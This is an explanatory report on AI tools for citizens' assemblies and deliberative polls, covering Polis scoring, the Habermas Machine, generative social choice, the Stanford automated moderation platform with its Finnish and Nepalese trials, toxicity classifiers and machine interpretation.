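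Counting how many people made a point requires knowing who spoke, and Cortico's and Dembrane's best-known assembly projects handled this differently. In Deschutes, Cortico's project, the researchers set out to identify the speakers. Dembrane deliberately doesn't, and Twiggs says this helped people in Derry feel safe after decades of conflict. But without a record of who spoke, one person making a point five times looks the same as five people agreeing. Codes such as "table 3, speaker B" would solve this, but a neighbour might still recognise a speaker from their story, so organisers also need rules on who can see the recordings.

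Links to quotations make a summary easier to trust, but members still don't do the sorting themselves. They do more of it when the software's summary is only a first draft that the group corrects. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that worked in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received a summary in their own language, reviewed by a facilitator, as a starting point for discussion. Few organisers could have produced these summaries overnight without software.

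People correcting a draft may overlook what it leaves out, because a wrong sentence is easier to notice than a missing one. The gap between 0.75 and 0.93 in the Department for Transport's tests suggests that reviewers may also accept too much of what they see. Each table could therefore write down its main points and its sharpest disagreement before looking at the draft. Members could then check the draft against their own list, and they would already have done some of the sorting themselves. For 30 people at five tables who share a language, cards on a wall may be enough for the rest of the sorting. The case for a machine draft is stronger when there are dozens of tables, because each member can hear only a small part of the discussion.

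## Combining opinions and drafting statements of agreement

A citizens' assembly eventually has to settle on a text that most of its members support. Three methods approach this differently. Polis has people vote on one another's statements and identifies those with support from opposing groups. The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, drafts one statement for a group to endorse. Generative social choice drafts several statements that together are meant to cover the range of views.

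| | Polis | Habermas Machine | Generative social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants supply | Short statements, and votes on other people's | A written opinion, rankings and a critique | Written answers and ratings |
| Who writes the final wording | Participants | A language model | A language model |
| What comes out | A list ranked by support across groups | One statement | A fixed number of statements, such as five |

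Polis is therefore an analytic tool, while the other two are generative.

### How Polis finds agreement between groups

Polis dates from 2012 and informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-hailing services such as Uber. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021), an organiser posts a question and can add a few statements to start the conversation. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements, which moderators may screen.

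The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map where people who voted alike are close together. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups based only on their votes, not on age or party.

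Each statement then gets a score for how well it does across the groups:

score = the product, over all groups, of (1 + agreements) ÷ (2 + votes)

Passes count as votes. The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted yet a neutral value of one half. Here are three statements in a conversation with two groups of 100 voters:

| Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Average support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
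| 65 | 65 | 65% | 66/102 × 66/102 = 0.419 |
| 95 | 40 | 67.5% | 96/102 × 41/102 = 0.378 |
| 95 | 45 | 70% | 96/102 × 46/102 = 0.424 |

The first statement scores higher than the second despite having less support overall, because its support is even across the groups. The third scores slightly higher than the first, even though fewer than half of group B agree with the third. A statement can therefore score highly without majority support in every group.

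The size of a group makes almost no difference to its weight. With two groups of 100 people and one of ten, a statement that the 200 support unanimously and the ten all reject scores 0.08, while one with 70% support in every group scores 0.32. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this is deliberate, to protect small groups from the majority. But it also means that any clique distinct enough for the software to treat as a group can prevent a high score for a proposal that nearly everyone else wants.

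### Why the choice of groups matters

The score protects only the groups that the software finds. A conversation about housing might involve 100 renters and 100 owners, with 70 people from the town and 30 from villages in each group. If the software separates renters from owners, a statement that everyone in the town supports and every villager rejects has 70% support in both groups and scores 0.48, higher than all three statements in the table. If the software separates the town from the villages instead, the same statement scores less than 0.02.

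In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise Polis mainly for this reliance on a single division. They also criticise Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh usually works with groups that organisers name in advance, and it scores a statement by its support in the group that favours it least.

The two scores can rank statements differently. In one of Blair and colleagues' examples, 60 of 100 people support a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. Remesh's score is highest if 60% of each group agrees. A simple product, which is Polis's formula without the added 1 and 2, is highest if all 30 members of the small group agree but only 30 of the 70 in the large group do. An organiser who wants proposals acceptable to most people on both sides should therefore look at the lowest level of support in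 any group as well as the product.

Blair and colleagues propose checking many divisions among voters instead of one. For each of the other statements, their method splits voters into those who approve of it and those who don't, and measures how well the statement being ranked does in both groups. It then averages the results. In the housing example, a statement about village buses would probably reveal the split that Polis missed. In tests on real data, missing votes also affected the method's rankings much less than Polis's. But because the method averages, a division that shows up in only a few statements has little effect on the result.

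Polis produces a list of statements, which someone still has to turn into a text. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) considers using language models for this and reports that the limited amount of text they could take in at once significantly affected the quality of the results. This limit matters much less now, because the largest models could take in about 1,000 times as much text in 2025 as in 2022.

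### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, who took some 15 minutes over each question:

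1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. The machine repeats the process to produce several winning drafts.
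5. The participants themselves rank these drafts, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote, which is useful because language models often produce several versions of the same text.

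Participants have the final vote, but only on drafts that got through the simulated one. If the smaller model misjudges what people want, they may never see the draft they would have liked best. DeepMind trained this model on rankings from earlier participants, and the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The trained system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2024, which was given only instructions. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result may not hold for current ones.

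### What the experiments found

All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and most came from an online recruitment platform.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | A statement by the machine and one by a person | Groups preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| Three main experiments | 1,692 in 349 groups | First and revised statements; views before and after | People preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time; division fell |
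| Critiques withheld | 245 in 50 groups | Revised statements written with and without the critiques | Groups ranked those written with the critiques higher |
| Opinions only | 372 in 75 groups | Views before and after reading one another's opinions | No change in division |
| Virtual assembly | 200 people | Views before and after, in a representative sample | Division fell |

In the best-known result, groups preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This contrasts with the German survey, whose respondents had seen no AI output. But the margin was modest, and the mediators were amateurs. The researchers picked them at random from the participants, trained them briefly and offered them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Neither the machine nor the mediators could revise their statements after critiques, so the experiment doesn't show how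 the full process compares with a skilled facilitator who can ask people what they meant.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the mediators' statements. People still agreed with the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The machine was also faster, taking seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

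Tessler and colleagues measured division by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A wider gap means less division. In the main experiments, the gap grew by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five changes sides and turns a three-to-two split into four to one, the gap grows from 20 points to 60. The average effect is therefore about the same as one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first of the three experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

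Reading other people's opinions had no such effect, so the group statement seems to matter. But people in that comparison group didn't hold a conversation, so the result can't show that the machine reduces division more than talking does. The AI may not be essential, because views converged by a similar amount when human mediators wrote the preferred statement, although this was an exploratory analysis. The benefit may come from having a person or an AI collect opinions privately and propose a common text.

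The Sortition Foundation recruited participants for the virtual assembly to match the British population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and considered nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence of shifts on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero emissions was weaker, and views on Brexit didn't change.

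Such shifts could mean that the machine was pushing people in one direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. But every group used the machine, so there was no group without it for comparison. The sessions also had no expert speakers or evidence phase, so they tested only the drafting stage of an assembly, with people who hadn't studied the questions first.

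### What happens to minority views

Members disagreed at the start in 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments. Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how much each side's opinions influenced the statements. The minority made up 29% of these groups on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statements. After the critiques, its influence rose to 36%.

Minority members gained influence over the text, but people's own views tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The influence figures are rough, because the embedding measure matched people's stated positions only moderately well (a correlation of 0.64).

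Even with an average of 36%, some groups could have ignored their minority completely. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Schulze method allows this because it is a majority rule. If three of five members rank a draft calling for a ban on cars in the town centre first and the other two rank it last, the draft wins however strongly those two object.

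In a more extreme example, a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable, the Schulze method in effect treats them as a single option. The insulting draft then becomes the group's statement if even a slight majority prefers it.

Chooi and colleagues would give groups a right to block statements in proportion to their size. A group can block a draft if there is a set of alternatives that all its members prefer to it, and

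share of alternatives in the set > 1 − share of participants in the group

With five people and 16 drafts, two people can block a draft if they both prefer the same ten others. In the example about cars, both prefer all 15 other drafts to the ban, so the ban is ruled out. Vote by Veto is one rule that respects this right. The five people take turns to strike out three drafts each, and the last draft wins.

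In simulations, the Schulze method and simple plurality voting sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Language models that wrote their own compromise did well, unless they were poorly matched to the population. ChatGPT generated the statements and preferences for these tests by playing different people, so the simulations show how the rules perform but not how often real minorities lose out. The blocking right is still a sensible addition to the Habermas Machine, because it would take participants little effort and protect them in every group, not just on average. Its value depends on the range of drafts, though, because a minority offered 16 versions of the majority's view can only choose between those.

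### Several statements instead of one

When opinion is evenly split, as in the earlier rent-cap example, an assembly may do better to publish two statements than to look for a compromise. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to write a set of statements that is guaranteed not to overlook any large group.

For n people and k statements, the method assigns each person to one statement, in groups of equal size. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has 20 people. The set fails the test if there is a group of people, a possible statement and a rating such that:

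- the group has at least n ÷ k members (here 20)
- all of them would give the possible statement that rating or higher
- all of them give their assigned statement a lower rating.

The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not only those participants proposed. But if one of the 20 is satisfied at that level, the group has no claim, even if the other 19 are unhappy.

The method builds the set one statement at a time. In a group of 100, a language model looks for a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible. The software assigns it to the 20 people who should like it most, removes them and repeats the process with the remaining 80. The language model also predicts the ratings, since nobody could rate every draft.

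In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write down their views on abortion policy and had GPT-4o produce five statements from these. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that made the ratings as high as possible. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one person chose a level below "well".

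Much of this success probably comes from offering five statements on a subject where many people hold one of a few familiar positions. When the researchers just asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 out of 100 people gave their match one of the top two ratings. The more elaborate method satisfied six more people, a difference that could be due to chance. Its main advantage is the guarantee, which a plain request to a chatbot doesn't provide.

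The proof assumes that the model's answers are perfect, but GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by almost one level on average. It did put 87% of pairs of ratings in the right order. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the guarantee to inaccurate models by adding a margin for error, which includes twice the error in the predicted ratings. If predictions can be off by a full level, a group could be two levels worse off without breaking the guarantee.

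A more direct and convincing check is to have participants vote on one another's statements alongside the machine's, as Fish and colleagues suggest. If 20 people all prefer a participant's statement, by the test above, organisers should reject the set. Fish and colleagues ran a partial version, looking for groups who would have been better off with one of the plain chatbot's statements. The largest such group had five people, well short of 20.

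In 2025, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* described this as the only method with provable guarantees of representation. The blocking right that Chooi and colleagues proposed a year later provides such a guarantee for a single statement. An assembly could use both, producing a set of statements early on to show members where they differ and later a single draft of the recommendations they share.

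### The debate over AI-written consensus

Some critics object to the Habermas Machine's aim of consensus, however effective it is, because people can deliberate well and still disagree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas didn't think that people should organise a discussion around reaching agreement.

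In a 2026 paper that draws on the experiments, Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" doesn't have to mean shared beliefs. It can be a set of points that people accept for the purpose of the discussion, or a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. This answers the charge that the machine must hide disagreement. But DeepMind trained it on how strongly people endorsed statements and how highly they rated the statements' quality, not on whether anyone had weighed the arguments. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if a group shares a mistake, the machine can produce a popular statement that repeats it.

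A second worry is that consensus becomes bland as groups grow. A statement that 1,000 people can endorse may be much less specific than one that five people can agree on. Tessler and colleagues accept that this could happen, and that it would be hard to check whether a statement faithfully reflects 1,000 opinions. They suggest working in stages. The 1,000 people would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. Participants could inspect the text at every stage.

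Working in stages makes the process easier to check, but it can eliminate a minority's view early. A view held by 100 of 1,000 participants may have only one supporter at each table. If every table leaves it out of its statement, it disappears in the first round. Under Fish and colleagues' method, those 100 people would have a claim to their own statement if organisers published ten. Organisers who work in stages should at least list the points each table left out and look for repeats.

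Participants also write to the machine privately and never speak to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues see some advantages in privacy, since people may be franker when nobody can judge them. In surveys, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. Tessler and colleagues concede that trust and empathy may suffer, and that researchers don't yet know whether people need these to accept and carry out a group's decisions.

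As with summaries, participants at each table could talk first and then correct the software's draft. Tessler and colleagues suggest something similar, but the 2024 experiments didn't test it.

*Habermolt* (2026), by contrast, proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that human attention now limits AI-mediated deliberation, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Using AI representatives might let more people take part in name, but it removes most of what members of an assembly gain from being there. It also goes well beyond what most people in the Global Dialogue survey would accept.

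Whoever builds or configures the system has power over the result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation method all reflect assumptions about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart add that technical fixes of this kind can take the politics out of political questions. In DeepMind's 2024 experiments, for example, researchers wrote 175 sample questions, a language model expanded them to 10,000, and the team screened out those it considered unsafe, unclear or unlikely to produce a varied discussion. That is reasonable for an experiment, but in an assembly the same screening would decide what members could discuss.

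Tessler and colleagues respond that the voting rule is a visible part of the system, which organisers can change to give minorities more weight. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a compromise, because nobody can see how the chatbot weighed the opinions. The predicted rankings are harder to inspect, and they may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct the predictions.

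This would help honest participants, but it could also help people who want to manipulate the result, because the system assumes that everyone is sincere. Critiques gave the minority extra influence, so a member who broadly likes the first statement might do better by pretending to object to it. Tessler and colleagues call for research on such tactics and say they don't know whether people would act in good faith when real political decisions are at stake. An assembly can limit the damage by discussing the critiques openly before any revision, so that members have to defend their objections to the people they affect.

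## Moderating and facilitating discussion

For members to defend their objections to one another, someone has to share out speaking turns and stop a few people from dominating. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, the best-documented attempt to automate this job, hosts video discussions without a human moderator, ideally for groups of 8 to 15.

Gelauff and colleagues count more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025, and 54 deliberations with at least 100 people by December 2025. Some of these were classroom exercises rather than deliberative polls. In the largest, held in December 2022, 7,863 people from 32 countries used 19 languages to discuss bullying in virtual worlds.

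### How the platform runs a discussion

Organisers originally assigned people to rooms in advance, but they couldn't predict who would turn up. The software now fills one room at a time, drawing at random from those who have arrived. Latecomers often end up together in the last rooms, so those groups are less random than the others.

Microphones are off by default. A participant clicks to request a turn, joins a queue that everyone can see, and normally gets 45 seconds. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, for example to report a sound problem, and the speaker's clock stops meanwhile.

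Chwalisz and colleagues write that the platform gives everyone the same amount of speaking time, but it limits only the length of each turn, and people can rejoin the queue as often as they like. A 40-minute discussion among ten people has room for about 53 full turns. If six people take two turns each, they speak for a minute and a half each, while the other four can take about ten turns each and speak for nearly eight minutes. The developers also tried a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable, but early tests favoured the simple one because people could see how it worked.

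Private nudges encourage quiet people to speak. If nobody talks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a nudge, and a person who has been silent for a set time, typically three minutes, gets one individually. A facilitator in a physical room would usually have to prompt that person in front of the group. Organisers vet the arguments on the agenda in advance, and software tracks in the transcript which of them the group has discussed. It can then send a quiet participant a nudge with a question about the least-discussed one.

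The platform skips some nudges at random so that the developers can measure their effect. But from February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept any nudges from appearing, while the logs recorded them as shown. At least 12 of the 54 large deliberations took place in that period. A researcher unaware of the fault would probably conclude from those logs that nudges make no difference.

The software also divides the time between topics. At the start of each one, it calculates

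time for this topic = discussion time left × minutes planned for this topic ÷ minutes planned for all remaining topics

Suppose a group has 40 minutes for three topics, planned at 10, 10 and 20 minutes, and spends 12 on the first. The software splits the remaining 28 minutes in proportion to the planned times, so the second topic gets about 9. Any participant can call a private vote on moving on. It passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two in favour, so two people could move a group of ten on if the others ignored the vote. If the group hasn't moved on by 120% of a topic's allotted time, the software moves it on. The last topic ends at 100%.

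The platform detects abuse by scoring the live transcript for toxicity and checking it against a list of words. Participants can also report one another. If abuse is possible, the software polls everyone in the room except the person reported and whoever made the report, then alerts a human supervisor. The supervisor can message the person, mute them temporarily or remove them. Supervisors can also enter a room unseen. Organisers should tell participants this, since the OECD's principles call for private small-group discussions.

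| Job | What the software uses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning rooms | Random draw | Software, though staff can move people |
| Sharing out turns | Queue and timer | Software |
| Prompting quiet people | Timer | The participant, who can ignore the nudge |
| Raising neglected arguments | Language processing and a vetted list | The participant |
| Changing topic | Timer and vote | The group, until time runs out |
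| Handling abuse | Speech recognition, toxicity score and word list | Human supervisors |

Most of the moderation therefore follows fixed rules and needs no AI. Language processing helps with two of the six jobs, and in both a person decides what to do with the result.

### Automated moderation or an AI facilitator?

The OECD describes the platform as having an "AI facilitator", but its developers describe automated moderation without a "moderator persona". Recorded audio introduces each topic, but no artificial character comments on what people say, sums it up or asks a follow-up question. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls the platform "AI-Assisted" rather than AI-facilitated because the group makes key decisions, such as whether a proposal has had enough discussion.

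Both descriptions are fair, but they understate how much the rules control the discussion. The timer ends a turn after 45 seconds, even if the speaker is halfway through describing a parent's death. A human facilitator could let the person finish. Participants can vote to leave a topic early but can't vote for longer turns, because the organisers set the time limit.

As with the lottery, organisers should describe the platform to participants accurately, for instance as software that times their turns and alerts staff to possible abuse.

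Moderating a deliberative poll is unusually easy to automate because the moderators do so little. Their guidelines tell them not to add information, correct false statements, take a show of hands or push for consensus, and software can follow these rules without having to do anything. In a citizens' assembly, facilitators also have to help a divided group agree on a text. Good results from automated moderation in deliberative polls therefore don't show that a citizens' assembly could manage without human facilitators.

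### The trials in Finland and Nepal

The most informative trial took place at Finland's Citizens' Parliament, a deliberative poll held in November 2023 on four citizens' initiatives, two about drugs and two about fuel. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues invited 30,000 people, of whom 671 took part (*Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, 2024). They randomly assigned 237 to the Stanford platform, 234 to video calls with a human moderator and 200 to discussions at a Helsinki hotel, also with human moderators.

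The same moderators worked online and at the hotel. They attended four training sessions and were given written instructions to step in only if discussion stalled or if someone dominated, stayed silent or was disrespectful.

Jäske (2024), in *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, gives the average support for each proposal before and after the discussions, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Automated, online | Human moderator, online | Human moderator, in person |
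|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolish the extra vehicle tax on diesels | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |

Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, conclude that opinions changed by slightly different amounts but that the setting didn't affect the outcomes overall. That fits the results on the drug questions, where opinions in the automated groups moved a little further than in the online groups with human moderators.

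It fits the question about fuel prices less well. Support fell by 0.4 points in the automated online groups, 1.4 in the online groups with human moderators and 1.8 in person. With about 235 people in each online setting, chance could easily explain the one-point gap between the two only if individual changes had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, which would be very large on this scale. A smaller standard deviation would be enough if people in the same small group changed their views in similar ways, but the gap still looks real. Jäske also describes fuel taxation as technical and harder to discuss than drugs. Human moderators may help more with such subjects, though one question isn't enough to establish that.

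Participants learned in every setting. The average share of knowledge questions they answered correctly rose from 31% to 51% in the automated groups, from 32% to 58% in the online groups with human moderators, and from 30% to 54% in person.

The settings differed most clearly in how people experienced the discussion. More than 90% of all participants were satisfied with the event, but satisfaction was lowest in the automated groups. Those groups also gave the lowest ratings for the fairness of the moderation, for feeling heard and for daring to say what they thought. They were the least likely to feel that they had played an important part, or that others had given reasons for their opinions. According to Jäske, ratings of the discussion differed significantly between the settings. This is hard to reconcile with a comment by Grönlund, which Lovio quotes in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’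 Parliament*, that the setting didn't seem to affect participants' experience significantly.

People found the software less fair than human moderators, even though it applies the same rules to everyone. This may be because they expect a fair moderator to notice who is struggling to get a word in, while a queue favours those who click first. But the fairness results are based on opinions rather than speaking time, and a group may feel that everyone had a fair chance even though two people did most of the talking. The platform records every turn, so researchers could compare speaking times in its groups with those in recordings of the other groups.

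The trial also can't show how much of the difference was due to the missing moderator. The online groups with human moderators met on Zoom, where people can talk fairly freely, while the automated groups had the queue and timed turns. Participants may have disliked the queue more than the absence of a person. Meeting by video was probably not the main problem. In its 2025 workshops, Nesta randomly assigned participants to meet online or in person with the same team of facilitators, and found no evidence that in person was better.

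In May 2025, Reul and colleagues ran a second randomised comparison, in Nepal, between participants on the platform and others meeting in person. Gelauff and colleagues report that 268 people joined the platform's rooms for a 90-minute, audio-only session on agricultural policy. The Finnish finding that opinions changed similarly in both groups mostly held in Nepal, despite greater technical difficulties. The trial took place during the year when the nudges weren't appearing, so it tested the queue, timer and agenda without them. Opinions can evidently change in much the same way without nudges, but quiet people may still have spoken less.

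*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports on the platform's large American trial in 2021, which compared 962 people who deliberated about climate and energy with 661 who didn't. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. This is good evidence that a deliberative poll with automated moderation changes opinions, but it doesn't show whether human moderators would have done better. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in earlier projects had rated human moderators. The Finnish ratings are stronger evidence because participants there were randomly assigned to a type of moderation.

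### How software scores abuse and tone

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely a remark is to be abusive. Its developers train it on comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. The program converts a new remark into numbers and combines them into a single total, z. A typical last step turns this total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The score is 0.5 when z is 0 and 0.88 when z is 2. The organiser chooses a threshold, such as 0.8, and the software raises an alert when the score is above it.

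The score depends on the words, but whether a remark is abusive also depends on who says it, to whom and why. In "My landlord told me to go back where I came from", the speaker is reporting abuse they received. "This is bloody disgraceful, my son waited nine hours" expresses anger at a hospital, not at anyone in the room. "People like you always struggle with numbers" is an insult, but it contains no rude words and could easily pass.

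Dialect causes further errors. Toxicity classifiers have tended to rate African American English as more offensive than comparable standard English, partly because the people who labelled the training examples did so too. In a spoken discussion, speech recognition may also mistranscribe an unfamiliar accent, so that the classifier receives an offensive word the speaker never said. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that newer classifiers are much better than older ones at judging toxicity in context. But a tool can improve on average and still make more mistakes about some groups, so organisers should compare how often it wrongly flags speakers of different dialects and accents.

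Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. The 2022 poll on virtual worlds had 890 room sessions. If each contained 50 remarks and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, supervisors would receive about 445 false alarms. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce that number but let more abuse through.

On the Stanford platform, a false alarm also affects the group, because the software polls participants before alerting a supervisor, and they have to consider whether an innocent speaker was abusive. It would be kinder to send the software's own alerts straight to a supervisor and poll the group only when a participant reports someone.

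The German survey's "tone and authenticity" task goes further, with AI judging the mood and sincerity of the discussion. Software can make a reasonable guess at whether words are friendly or angry, but a transcript contains much less evidence of sincerity. A nervous person may hesitate while telling the truth, and a practised campaigner can sound heartfelt. Organisers could use a tone score to decide which room to check, but they shouldn't use it to judge individuals.

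Gelauff's team has used a language model to estimate the quality of each contribution from the transcripts, and describes the results as "somewhat noisy". Errors in such scores do less harm after a discussion than during it, because they can distort a research finding but can't silence a participant. For the same reason, the platform's developers require a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussions.

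### Suggesting politer wording and joining the discussion

Software can also help people phrase what they want to say. In a 2023 experiment, Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, a language model suggested more considerate versions of one person's messages, which that person could send, edit or ignore. The suggestions improved the tone and the reported quality of the conversations without changing people's views on gun policy. The model was GPT-3, so current models should write better suggestions. The method suits typed chats between two people, but in a spoken discussion a participant would have to stop and read suggestions before every remark.

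Chwalisz and colleagues object to a stronger version, in which software softens harsh language before the other person sees it. They call this an "F-bomb translator" and argue that it could make people less able to tolerate conflict, which deliberation should teach them to handle. It would also hide how strongly someone feels. A suggestion the speaker can refuse avoids much of this problem, because the speaker still decides how angry to sound. Enríquez and colleagues favour offering alternative phrasings, as long as moderation does not suppress real disagreement.

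Other researchers have let a language model take part in the discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that introduces arguments the group has missed. The range of arguments grew even when participants knew the bot was an AI, so organisers wouldn't have to hide this to get the benefit.

The Stanford platform handles missing arguments more cautiously, by showing one participant an argument from a vetted list and letting them decide whether to raise it. A bot that raises the argument itself is more certain to get it heard, but it may phrase the argument badly, and there may be nobody willing to defend it. Hearing a wider range of arguments is also not enough, since members still have to weigh them.

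Leading a live group involves more than adding arguments. Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) note in *PerspectiveMod* that human moderators of online discussions have many tasks besides policing content. A model leading an assembly table would have to notice when two people are talking past each other, decide whether to interrupt, and help them agree on a wording. There is much less evidence for this than for timers and queues. A useful trial would compare a language model with both a trained facilitator and a simple queue, because without the queue researchers couldn't tell whether the language model added anything.

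### Power, emotion and the cost of human facilitators

The political theorist Nardine Alnemr objects that automated facilitation misses power and emotion. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each get 45 seconds to discuss evictions. The landlord talks fluently about "possession orders", and the tenant, who has been through one, gets upset and stops early. Both were allotted the same time, but the landlord has had far more influence. A good facilitator would give the tenant time to continue and ask the landlord to explain the term.

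Chwalisz and colleagues describe similar cases. People burst into tears fairly often in deliberations and need time to recover. Two participants may need to exchange a few quick questions before the group can go on. An introvert may prefer to listen for most of a session and speak near the end, but the platform would nudge that person after three minutes. One facilitator told the researchers that rigid turn-taking could make some people feel anxious or silenced.

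The Finnish ratings give this objection some support, since people in the automated groups felt less heard and less able to speak honestly. But the ratings don't show that power or emotion was the reason.

Supporters of AI facilitation usually reply that human facilitators are expensive and vary in quality. They are right about the cost, since staffing the rooms in the 2022 poll would have required trained people in 19 languages for a total of 1,736 scheduled hours. In Finland, Herne told Lovio that automated online discussion was considerably cheaper. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that skilled facilitators are scarce and that even well-trained ones miss things.

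The uneven skill of human moderators is a weaker argument for automation. The Finnish moderators included both professionals and non-professionals, according to Huttunen's *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion*, which surveyed 20 of them. Participants still rated the human-moderated groups higher than the automated ones, despite any differences in the moderators' skill. A poor facilitator also affects only about ten people at a time, while a software fault can affect every room, as the missing nudges did for a year.

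The case for automated moderation is therefore strongest when the alternative is to leave people out. An organiser who can pay for 20 facilitators but wants 200 groups to talk could reasonably accept slightly less satisfied participants. An assembly of 40 people needs only about five facilitators, and they do much more than share out speaking turns. Replacing them would save little, but software could help by transcribing the discussion and privately showing facilitators which participants haven't spoken. The facilitator can then judge whether a quiet participant is being shut out or is still thinking.

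## Translation between participants

A participant may also stay quiet because they can't follow the others' language. Translation can help, but it covers three tasks, some harder than others.

Documents are the easiest to translate, because the text is finished before anyone needs it and a person can check the machine's draft. Written contributions, such as online posts and draft recommendations, arrive continuously, and people want to read them at once. Nobody checks most of these translations, although a reader who doubts one can often go back to the original. Live speech is the hardest, because the software has to keep up with people who change what they are saying halfway through a sentence, and listeners have no time to compare the translation with the original.

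The German survey treated translation as a single task, so it couldn't show whether people feel the same about a translated leaflet as about a synthetic voice in their headphones. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also give no separate result for translation in their text.

### How software interprets speech

The usual system has three steps. Speech recognition turns the speaker's words into text, a translation model converts the text into another language, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so a misheard word usually becomes a mistranslated one, and errors accumulate as they do with summaries. If recognition and translation each get 95% of sentences right, about 90% come through correctly. Going through a third language, such as English, adds another step and could lower that to 86%.

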